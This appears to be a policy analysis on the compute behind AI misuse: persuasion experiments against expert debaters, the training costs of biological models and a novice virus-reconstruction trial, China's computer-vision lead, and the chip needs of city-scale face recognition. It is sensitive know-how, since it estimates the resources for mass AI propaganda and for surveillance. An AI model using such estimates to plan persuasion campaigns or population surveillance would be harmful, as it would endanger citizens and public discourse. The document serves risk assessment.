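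But a large model picked the small model's replies. This judge was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. Someone working entirely offline would need a judge that runs on their own hardware, and the researchers did not test a small one. Collecting the conversations would also take money and time, though anyone who published a trained judge would remove that obstacle for everyone else.

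Results for newer models are similar. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares four of them and finds Claude Sonnet 4 the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. Grok 4's training run was among the largest of 2025, so a very large run doesn't guarantee a persuasive model. The most recent models in the comparison outperformed real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched, but this improvement could come from later training as easily as from scale.

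### Faster than a champion debater

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six frontier models with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best human persuaders could win £1,000.

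| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 |

The last row helps explain the others. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and this number predicted persuasion very closely across all the groups.

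The experiment cannot show whether larger models are still more persuasive, because every AI in it was a frontier model and the researchers didn't vary model size. The explanation suggests that a small model could do much of the same, since small models write at least as fast as large ones. Small models make more mistakes, and in the 2025 experiments larger models were more accurate given the same later training. But mistakes may not matter much to a propagandist. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when a partner had been making things up. Running the same contest with an 8-billion-parameter model would test directly whether small models can persuade as well.

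Frontier AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in a separate experiment, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence, and talking to canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a clear effect.

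Running such conversations on a large scale takes little hardware. The AI writes roughly 2,500 tokens in a conversation of about six and a half exchanges. Ten million conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2.5 × 10¹⁰, or 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One server with eight H100s could do this in a day and a half at 40% of its peak speed, or in about two weeks at a more realistic 4%. Choosing the best of 12 replies would take about 12 servers for the same two weeks, plus the compute for the judge.

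It would be much harder to get ten million people to discuss politics with a stranger for 14 minutes, which the study's participants were paid to do. A propagandist also needs accounts that a platform won't close, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how well it persuades them. A propagandist who lacks an audience would therefore gain little by paying for a bigger model.

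### Biological models are small by frontier standards

Unlike propaganda, a biological attack could be catastrophic if it succeeded even once. Biological threats also involve two kinds of AI. General models such as ChatGPT can explain scientific work to a beginner. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, defines biological tools as narrow but highly capable systems trained on biological data. These tools might, for example, predict the shape of a protein or help to design a new one.

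Training these biological models takes far less compute than training a frontier model. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a protein model with 98 billion parameters that took just over 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which Biohub believed was a record for biology. Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, so the 6ND rule gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

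| Model | What it models | Training FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Shapes of proteins | 10²⁰ | 4 minutes |
| ESM3 | Proteins | just over 10²⁴ | 29 days |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 65 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | nearly 10²⁷ | about 80 years |

ESM3 and Evo 2 are among the biological models that used the most training compute. Epoch AI finds that the leading protein language models, the group to which ESM3 belongs, use about ten times as much as more specialised tools. A university or a medium-sized company could therefore train most biological models, if it had the data and the expertise. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that a 2023 US presidential order set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, requiring developers to report those trained with more than 10²³ operations. A cluster of 1,000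 H100s can perform that many in three days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biological models might not stay small. Latent Space's *ESM*, an interview with Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, presents their abilities as growing predictably with compute, like those of language models. If that continues, the owners of large clusters could build biological tools that nobody else can. But Villalobos and Atanasov, who catalogued more than 360 biological models for Epoch AI, found that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably. Biohub's newer model, ESMC-6B, has 6 billion parameters, a small fraction of ESM3's. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 12 gigabytes, so a gaming graphics card could run it.

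Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that these tools may be more dangerous than chatbots and will probably need different policies. Chatbots have had most of the attention, although the idea that they could help a beginner start a pandemic is controversial. Zakaria's *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) says that models that speed up work on drugs and vaccines could also help someone create new pathogens or get around existing treatments.

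RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, built the index in Zakaria's title to identify which biological AI tools deserve most concern. It assesses a tool by how useful its abilities would be for misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. These criteria suit small models better than a limit on training compute does, because a tool trained in a few minutes could still score highly on all three. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* is a follow-up project.

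Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index keeps the names of its finalist tools secret. Publishing them could help criminals choose which tools to seek out. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing the ratings with the tools' training compute to see whether the most worrying ones really are small.

A trained biologist can use a biological tool directly, but a beginner would find it hard and may need help from a large general model. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, examines agents that plan scientific work and operate the specialised tools themselves. If a beginner can get nothing useful from a tool without such an agent, the threat from that beginner depends on the large cluster that trained the agent, even though the tool itself took little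 compute to train.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters for dangerous requests switched off.

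The researchers had decided in advance to measure success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded in all three. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it by a factor of 2.6.

Other measures favoured AI. 69% of people with AI succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. The AI group was also further ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

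The trial was too small to determine reliably whether AI helped, because the work proved harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore gives little support to the claim that AI makes no difference, though it counts against a very large effect from the models of that time.

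The models often gave participants wrong technical details, which beginners have trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn from video than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lost some of their confidence in it, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

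More computing power at the point of use would have done little to help the trial's participants. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in the whole trial. For a model like DeepSeek's V3, one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do the arithmetic for that many tokens in about four minutes. People who used more tokens per session did no better in the cell task.

These results apply to models from mid-2025; GPT-5 came out when the trial was more than half over. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, since later models, better interfaces or more practice with AI could help beginners more. If a future general model does enable a novice to do the work, a company with a large cluster will almost certainly have trained it. One copy would then be enough to do harm, and the main protection from limiting chips would be the usual lag of a few months before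 open-weight models catch up.

### Skill and materials

The trial also left out much of the work an attack would require. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of supplies, and they practised the steps as separate tasks without combining them into one project. An attacker would have to find a place to work, buy equipment and obtain materials without attracting attention, and then make everything function together. AI might help with the planning, but the trial didn't measure how much.

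A lack of laboratory skill may therefore hold back a beginner long before a lack of computing power does. Trained biologists can spot a model's mistakes, ask it better questions and use specialised tools without an AI agent's help, so they may gain more from AI than the novices did. Few people have both that training and a wish to cause mass harm. A shortage of advanced chips would hardly hinder those who do, because the specialised tools are small and many of the remaining steps are physical.

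Materials are harder to copy than model weights. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises a RAND report from August that proposes nine measures against an attack planned with AI. Some would restrict access to biological tools and sensitive data, which becomes difficult once people have downloaded them. Others would disrupt the supply of materials or improve public health preparedness, which RAND treats as a deterrent because an attack likely to fail is less attractive. A supplier who checks customers can refuse a suspicious order regardless of how much compute was used to train the buyer's model.

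## Does China lead in computer vision?

Computer vision software recognises people, objects or actions in images and video, so it can pick out a face in a crowd or help to aim a weapon. China may well lead in this field, depending on the measure, although its laboratories are some months behind American ones in general-purpose models, partly because they are short of chips. Researchers in China publish far more vision papers than those in any other country, and China grants most of the world's AI patents. But American AI patents are cited more often, and accuracy tests have not shown a lasting Chinese lead.

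### Counting papers

The most detailed count is *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), which used language models to sort English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 by problem. Of about 260,000 vision papers, some 14,000 dealt with six tasks useful for watching people: face recognition, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting, detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system, and re-identification (finding the same person again at another time or on another camera).

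Researchers in China wrote more than a third of the vision papers. Their share of the surveillance papers rose from 36% in 2015 to 42% in 2019. Re-identification grew fastest, from 150 papers a year to almost 600. China produced 56% of the re-identification papers over the five years and nearly two-thirds of them in 2019. The United States and its allies and partners together published about as much as China did, both in vision as a whole and in surveillance.

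Chinese vision researchers were not unusually interested in surveillance. It was the subject of 6% of their papers, compared with 4% in the United States and the European Union and 7–8% in India, South-East Asia and the Middle East. China's total number of surveillance papers was high because it published so much AI research and because 39% of that research was on vision, compared with 30% worldwide.

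Shared authorship makes national totals hard to interpret. Acharya and colleagues split the credit for joint papers, so China and the United States each got half the credit for a paper from Beijing and Pittsburgh. This cut the American total for surveillance papers by 30%, from 1,894 to 1,326, but the Chinese total by only 11%, from 6,293 to 5,600. The two countries wrote 525 of these papers together, so more than a quarter of the American papers had an author in China. The count also leaves out classified work, unpublished company research and anything in Chinese, and this last omission makes China's share look smaller than it was.

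More recent figures come from CVPR, the largest conference devoted to vision. Paper Copilot, an unofficial site that collects conference data, counts authorships, meaning one name on one paper. Its *CVPR 2024 Venue Overview* lists 7,145 from China and 3,271 from the United States. Its *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* lists 8,192 from China and 2,966 from the United States, with South Korea third at 636. Among the eight countries with the most authorships, China's share rose from 55% to 60%.

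A paper with ten authors counts ten times here, so the figures exaggerate the output of any country with large research teams. A single company can also change them noticeably. Google had 360 authorships in 2024, second only to Tsinghua University, but it fell out of the top eight in 2025 and was listed with no more than 196. If most of Google's authors work in the United States, that drop could explain more than half of the American decline. Google may have done less vision research, or published less of it, or the site may have grouped its laboratories differently.

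CVPR (2026) reports 4,089 accepted papers, 42% more than the year before, so a country can publish more papers at the conference while its share of the total falls.

Other counts show a smaller gap. zhangxinyue (2025) describes a report on AI research in which China published 40.8% more vision papers than the United States. Such differences are common because counts cover different journals and conferences and define "vision" differently. They change the size of China's lead in papers, but not whether it leads.

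### Which papers do other researchers cite?

China had a clear lead in computer vision research from 2020 to 2024, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think-tank in Canberra, added computer vision to its technology tracker in December 2025 and rated the risk of monopoly as "high". ASPI counts only the 10% of papers that other researchers cite most, because a country could publish the most papers and still produce few important ones.

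ASPI gives this rating when the leading country publishes more than three times as much of this research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field. In the 2026 update, four AI fields led by China have the rating, up from two.

ASPI uses "monopoly" to mean that a country is so far ahead in research that it may later dominate the technology, even though anyone can read the research. It treats its count as an early indicator, not a measure of present strength. Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* quotes ASPI as saying that China sometimes leads in research because it is behind in developing and selling the technology and is investing heavily to catch up.

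China's advantage does not hold among the most cited papers, at least for AI as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the 100 most cited AI papers of each year. Authors in the United States contributed to 46 of the papers from 2024 and authors in China to 41, with joint papers counted for both countries. For papers from 2021, the figures were 64 and 33.

Vision research has probably raised China's position in such lists. *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision* (Rodriguez, Toney and Flagg, 2020) reports that the United States led among the top 1% of AI papers by citations when vision research was excluded. The Stanford list does not separate vision from other AI research, so it cannot show which country leads among the few most influential vision papers. Citation counts also favour large research communities, because researchers tend to cite work from their own country,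 and many of the papers that could cite Chinese vision research are also Chinese.

### Patents

The United States began patenting vision technology earlier, but China overtook it within a few years. Rodriguez and colleagues, also at CSET, counted published applications and granted patents together and found that the Chinese total rose from 1,609 in 2016 to 14,545 in 2019, while the American total rose from 3,736 to 10,713. Most of the 2019 documents were probably applications, which an examiner may later reject.

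The applicants also differed. Universities made up 65 of the 100 organisations with the most vision patents in China, but only three of the top 100 in the United States, where companies did most of the patenting. Companies usually patent things they hope to sell or to stop rivals from selling, while universities may have other reasons and usually need a company's help to turn a patent into a product. The report that zhangxinyue describes suggests that such help is scarcer in China, where fewer than 15% of university researchers have ties to industry, compared with 37% at Carnegie Mellon University.

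The best recent figures cover all of AI rather than computer vision alone. According to Stanford HAI, China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%. However, American patents receive 51.9% of the citations from later patents, and Chinese patents receive 29.8%. Ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones.

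This suggests that many Chinese patents have little value, but citations are an unreliable measure of value. American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, which produces long lists of references. Inventors everywhere also mostly cite patents from their own country. Many Chinese patents are recent and have had less time to collect citations. Stanford HAI even finds that American filings cite Chinese patents far more often than Chinese filings cite American ones.

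### Whose research ends up in surveillance patents?

In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues looked for links between vision research and surveillance products. They examined more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. The number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

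The United States and China produced far more of these papers than any other country, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study. American and Chinese research have therefore both been main sources for surveillance technology. The large American role is partly due to the period studied, which includes years when China published much less vision research than it does now. A patent's citation of a paper also doesn't show that anyone built the invention, or in which country it was used.

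In a random sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, such as their faces and limbs, what they do while shopping, or what happens in homes, streets and offices. Acharya and colleagues classed about 5.5% of vision papers as surveillance research, but they counted only papers that named one of six tasks. They left out general work such as object detection, which is far more common, even though software that finds objects in a picture will usually find people too.

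The papers' wording makes such research harder to spot. Many refer to people as "objects", and Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, says the study found language that normalises surveillance or even hides it. A comparison of countries based on which papers mention surveillance would miss much of the relevant work in every country.

### Where the researchers are

The largest reported American lead is in the number of computer vision scholars. Computer Weekly's *China lags US in computer vision* describes a report by Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, written soon after the trade disputes of 2019, that put the United States ahead in vision hardware, talent and patents. According to the report, the United States had 2,219 vision scholars and China had 190, fewer than Britain, Germany or Canada.

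The figure of 190 cannot cover everyone doing vision research in China. Acharya and colleagues counted about 5,600 papers from Chinese institutions on surveillance tasks alone in five years, which would be 29 for each of the 190 scholars. The same newspaper report says that China accounted for 39% of the papers submitted to CVPR that year. The newspaper must have used a narrow definition, perhaps counting only the best-known researchers. Its finding on patents may be easier to reconcile with CSET's. China led in new filings by 2019, but the United States had been patenting for longer and may still have had more patents in total.

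The United States also leads in ASPI's newer figures, though these cover all 74 technologies in the tracker. It employed the largest share of the researchers who wrote the most cited 1% of papers published from 2020 to 2024, and China was only slightly ahead of the European Union. This is consistent with China's lead in highly cited vision papers, because these researchers are a much smaller group and work in many other fields. The figures are weak evidence about vision, but they are a reason not to assume that the country with the most papers also has the best researchers.

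### Tests of accuracy

Papers and patents do not measure how well the software works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how well face recognition software works. Developers from any country can submit their software, which NIST runs on photographs the developers have never seen.

There are two kinds of error. The software can miss a person who is in the database, or it can match a face to the wrong person. If f is the chance that it wrongly matches two different people, then searching a database of N people for somebody who isn't in it produces, on average, about

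$$F \approx N f$$

false matches. With a false match rate of one in a million and a database of 12 million people, each such search produces about 12 wrong names. A developer can make the software stricter, but it then misses more of the people it should find, so a fair comparison has to hold one kind of error fixed.

In 2018 NIST tested 127 face recognition programs from 39 developers. The best missed the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people, down from about 4% in 2014. Yitu, a Chinese company, and Microsoft were both among the most accurate. The result shows that Chinese face recognition was as good as any in the world by then, but not that it was clearly better. The top program may lead by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and another developer can overtake it with the next submission.

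The test has gaps that affect any national ranking based on it. Taking part is voluntary, so a company or security agency can withhold its best software from an American government laboratory, and the version a company submits may not be the one it sells. The 0.2% figure also comes from good portrait photographs, and the same software does worse on blurred faces from street cameras.

NIST's face test does not cover re-identification, the task in which China's research lead is largest. Researchers usually compare re-identification methods on public image sets. Accuracy on one set, filmed by six cameras at a supermarket, improved quickly from 2014 but then levelled off at 95%, according to Acharya and colleagues. In the most cited re-identification paper of 2019, researchers at several leading Chinese institutes used this set and suggested that better general methods for training neural networks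 had improved accuracy more than anything invented for re-identification. So hundreds of extra papers on a surveillance task don't necessarily produce better surveillance software, and an advance in general methods made anywhere can improve it.

### Companies, cameras and exports

Four companies are often cited as examples of China's strength in computer vision. Hikvision, based in Hangzhou, is the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, and its main shareholder is a state-owned electronics group. The other three began as software companies. Researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong founded SenseTime in 2014, and it has since expanded into general-purpose AI models. Megvii, in Beijing, became known for Face++, a face recognition service that other companies can build into their products. Yitu, in Shanghai, sold face recognition to police forces and also developed medical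 software.

Chinese vision companies raised $4.5 billion in venture capital from 2016 to 2018, more than those of any other country, according to Computer Weekly. In October 2019 the US government put all four companies on a trade blacklist, citing their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. American suppliers have since needed a licence to sell to them. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's computer vision unicorns face challenges on many fronts*, the loss of American suppliers had not threatened the companies' survival. Their bigger problem was that the Chinese market for government surveillance was filling up, and Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu were expanding into shops, health care and finance.

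Some of the research that Acharya and colleagues counted has reached the market. *Imagining machine vision*, a study of how Chinese firms present the technology, describes a promotional video in which CloudWalk, a smaller rival, advertises face recognition, crowd counting and re-identification. The video shows that CloudWalk wants to sell these products, but it is little evidence of how accurate they are or how many customers have bought them.

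China also has the most cameras. In 2019 the research firm IHS Markit forecast that the world would have a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, with more than half of them in China, which has less than a fifth of the world's people. But many cameras have no recognition software and only record. Acharya and colleagues point out that a government's power to watch its citizens also depends on how well it combines data from different sources, and on whether laws and institutions allow people to resist.

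The best-known study of exports, by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think-tank, also dates from 2019. It found Chinese companies supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. Much of the Chinese lead came from Huawei, which was active in at least 50 countries and sells networks and complete "safe city" systems as well as vision software, so the count covers more than computer vision. It also gives a single pilot project the same weight as a national camera network. Feldstein's figures support a Chinese lead in reaching foreign customers in 2019, but they don't show how much equipment anyone sold. American restrictions on the Chinese companies have also tightened since then.

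### Which leads are well supported?

Dividing the Chinese figure by the American one shows how much the answer depends on the measure. A ratio above 1 means China is ahead.

| Measure | Period | China ÷ US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted | 2024 | 6.2 | Stanford HAI |
| Surveillance papers, credit split | 2015–2019 | 4.2 | Acharya and colleagues |
| Surveillance papers, full credit to each | 2015–2019 | 3.3 | Acharya and colleagues |
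| Highly cited vision papers | 2020–2024 | more than 3 | The Strategist |
| Authorships at CVPR | 2025 | 2.8 | Paper Copilot |
| Vision patents and applications | 2019 | 1.4 | Rodriguez and colleagues |
| Top 100 AI papers | 2024 | 0.9 | Stanford HAI |
| Citations of AI patents | 2010–2024 | 0.6 | Stanford HAI |
| Vision scholars | around 2020 | 0.1 | Computer Weekly |

China almost certainly publishes the most computer vision research, since it ranks first in every count of papers, and the counts use different sources and methods. Its lead in highly cited vision papers is also well supported, though mainly by one organisation's tracker. The evidence that China has the most cameras and reaches the most foreign customers is older, but its leads were large and there is no sign that they have closed.

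It is much less certain that China leads in the quality of the technology. Chinese face recognition has matched the best in the world since at least 2018, but small differences in a voluntary test cannot establish that one country is ahead. The patent figures show how much Chinese organisations file, but they give conflicting pictures of how useful the inventions are. The evidence on researchers favours the United States, but some of it is implausible and the rest is not specific to vision.

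A lead in published research also does not stop other countries from using that research. Acharya and colleagues note that a smaller country with skilled engineers, such as Singapore or Israel, could adapt methods developed in the United States or China. China's clearest advantage is therefore in making cameras and installing them in large numbers, because other countries cannot gain that capacity from published papers.

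## How much computing power do surveillance and vision-guided weapons need?

China has more surveillance cameras than any other country, but a camera that only records needs no AI chip. Recognising people in the video takes computing power, though very little compared with language models. One core of a 2016 server processor can find a face in a photograph and match it in half a second. A few hundred data-centre chips could do the basic arithmetic of recognition for a city with a million cameras.

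### From a picture to a name

Face recognition software finds the faces in an image, converts each into a list of numbers called a vector, and compares that vector with others in a database. *FaceNet* (2015), a paper from Google, describes an early version in which a detector draws a tight box around each face and a neural network processes the pixels inside it.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *WebFace260M*, use a detector that also marks five points on each face, so that the software can turn and scale every face to the same position. Their network then converts the face into 512 numbers. Training teaches it to give two photographs of one person similar vectors and photographs of different people dissimilar ones. To compare vectors a and b, the software calculates their cosine similarity:

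$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity s is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The software reports a match if s is above a threshold the operator chooses. The network also works on people who were not in its training data, so police can add someone to a watch list with a single photograph.

Zhu and colleagues report that their main network, ResNet-100, uses 12.1 billion FLOP to convert one face into a vector. Vision researchers often count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, so the figure may be 24 billion if the two are counted separately, as they are for language models. Searching a database of 12 million vectors takes about another 12 billion. For comparison, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion FLOP to generate one token, enough to convert between 33 and 67 faces.

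Smaller networks are faster but less accurate. With ResNet-100, the whole process takes 481 milliseconds on one processor core. The best of the light systems that Zhu and colleagues tested takes 89 milliseconds. At a setting that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, the light system fails to match 12.4% of pairs of the same person, compared with 3.0% for the ResNet-100 system.

### What does a vision model cost to train?

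Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-100 on 42 million faces, going through the set 20 times. Each face takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as in use, so the total is between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training took 233 hours on one machine with eight chips. The system they entered in NIST's face recognition tests ranked third among 430 entries. It used a larger network that needs about twice as much arithmetic per face and took several times as many chip-hours to train.

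General vision models, which learn to describe any image and can be used for many tasks, take more computing power to train. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned from images without human labels. Training took a million steps of 3.7 million tokens (small squares of an image) each. By the 6ND rule, that comes to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The reported 61,440 H100-hours would give about 9 × 10²² FLOP at 40% of peak speed, so 10²³ is a reasonable round figure.

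The table compares these models with DINOv3's predecessor, *DINOv2* (2023), and with CAPI, the model in *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025). The FLOP figures for CAPI and DINOv2 assume A100 chips, the generation before the H100, running at 40% of their peak speed.

| Model | Chip-hours, final run | Chip-hours, whole project | Training FLOP | Final run on 1,000 H100s |
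|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-100 for faces | 1,864 | not given | 3–6 × 10¹⁹ | 1–3 minutes |
| CAPI | 5,763 | 3.75 million | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 hours |
| DINOv2 | 22,000 | about 4.8 million | 10²² | 7 hours |
| DINOv3 | 61,440 | about 9 million | 10²³ | 2.6 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 700 million | not given | nearly 10²⁷ | about 80 years |

Even DINOv3's final training run used roughly one ten-thousandth as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's. But each of the three general vision projects used between about 150 and 650 times as much compute in total as its final run. The whole DINOv3 project took over three times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3's final run. A laboratory with 1,000 H100s could repeat DINOv3's final run in a few days but would need a year to repeat the whole project.

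People who use such a model don't have to repeat this work. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes adapting DINOv2 to recognise British wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras. The adaptation took about 44 minutes on one graphics card and used 3.8 gigabytes of its memory. Someone with enough labelled pictures of military vehicles could presumably adapt a model to recognise those, and outsiders might never learn of it. *Position* (2026) checked ten models on Hugging Face and found chip-hours disclosed for four of the five base models but none of the five adapted ones.

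### A city with a million cameras

The number of chips a city needs depends mainly on how many images it analyses:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{cameras} \times \text{frames per second} \times \text{FLOP per frame}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Suppose a city analyses five frames a second from each of a million cameras, at 20 billion FLOP a frame. That takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 250 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. Renting those chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $4.4 million a year. Even at $100 each, the cameras would cost $100 million before installation.

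Twenty billion FLOP is a reasonable allowance for finding the faces in a frame. The detectors in *Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection* (2021) use between 0.5 and 34 billion operations on an image about 640 pixels across. Converting each face into a vector takes another 24 billion FLOP. If the software did this for ten faces in every frame, the city would need about 3,300 H100s. A sensible system would track each face from frame to frame and convert it perhaps once every ten seconds, which would bring the number back down to about 310.

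Real systems would probably need more hardware than this. Small vision models often run well below a chip's peak speed, and at 10% of peak the system would need 1,000 chips instead of 250. With 250 chips, each would also have to decompress 4,000 video streams, far more than an H100's built-in decoders can handle. If each camera sends 4 megabits a second, the network has to carry 4 terabits a second.

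Processing the video inside the cameras avoids much of this. The city's 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is 10¹¹ per camera, which a small chip in the camera can supply. *RetinaFace* (2019) describes a one-megabyte face detector and reports its speed on both a cheap ARM processor and a data-centre chip. The detector scores 78.2% on the hardest test images, compared with 91.8% for a 262-megabyte version. Better designs have since narrowed such gaps. A camera that converts each face to a vector can send about one kilobyte per face instead of continuous video.

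Good training data can be harder to get than chips. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same network on their own set of 42 million pictures of faces instead of a widely used set of 5.8 million, the share of true matches it missed fell from 9.9% to 3.0%. They collected their pictures from the internet, but a government also has identity photographs and street video. One police contract in Heilongjiang, a province in north-eastern China, called for a face recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

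Police officers also have to check the matches. Suppose each camera sees 1,000 faces a day and the software compares them with a watch list of 10,000 people. With a false match rate of one in a million, each camera would produce 10 false alarms a day, or 10 million across a city with a million cameras. A rate 100 times lower would still leave 100,000 a day, and the software would miss more of the people on the list. A police force would run short of officers long before it ran short of computing power, so it would have to use a shorter list or act only on repeated matches.

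### Does face recognition suppress protest?

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies gave to face recognition companies. It makes this comparison by prefecture (an area below a province) and quarter.

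Security agencies bought more face recognition technology and high-resolution cameras after unrest. An increase of about 18 reported events (one standard deviation) was followed in the next quarter by roughly 0.7 more face recognition contracts (0.20 standard deviations). Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, so agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

Prefectures with more unrest may differ in other ways, such as economic growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest they could predict from the combination of the weather and whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect on contracts rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

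To find out whether the technology worked, they tested whether weather that usually favours protest had less effect where the police had already bought more of it:

$$U_{it} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3 W_{it}A_{i,t-1} + \text{controls}$$

U is unrest in prefecture i and quarter t, W measures how favourable the weather is to protest, and A is the stock of security AI contracts up to the previous quarter. In the first version of the model, β₂ is 0.92 and β₃ is −0.23, so a one-standard-deviation increase in A reduces the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had also bought many cameras, the reduction was more than half.

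Two further checks support the explanation. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-security bodies made no clear difference, nor did cameras without face recognition. Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of those recruits worked at desks.

The evidence that AI suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence on government purchases. Unlike the weather, the purchases were under the government's control, and prefectures that bought more AI may also have cracked down in other ways. In two of the four versions of the model, the main result is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The study also relies on news reports, which miss some unrest. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI. The study doesn't count arrests or people too frightened to protest, so it can't show how many people the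 technology harmed.

Companies benefited from the contracts too. A company whose first security contract followed unrest developed about ten more software products within two years, an increase of nearly half, and some were for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The companies may have gained as much from police data as from the money.

### Which governments buy it?

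*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. The search for deals started from the sources behind Steven Feldstein's 2019 study of exports, so the two studies aren't independent evidence of China's lead.

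Chinese and American exports differ more clearly in their buyers than in their totals. About half of Chinese deals went to autocracies and weak democracies, while American deals went mostly to mature democracies. Relative to China's exports of other advanced technologies, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than other countries to buy Chinese surveillance AI. American exports showed no such bias.

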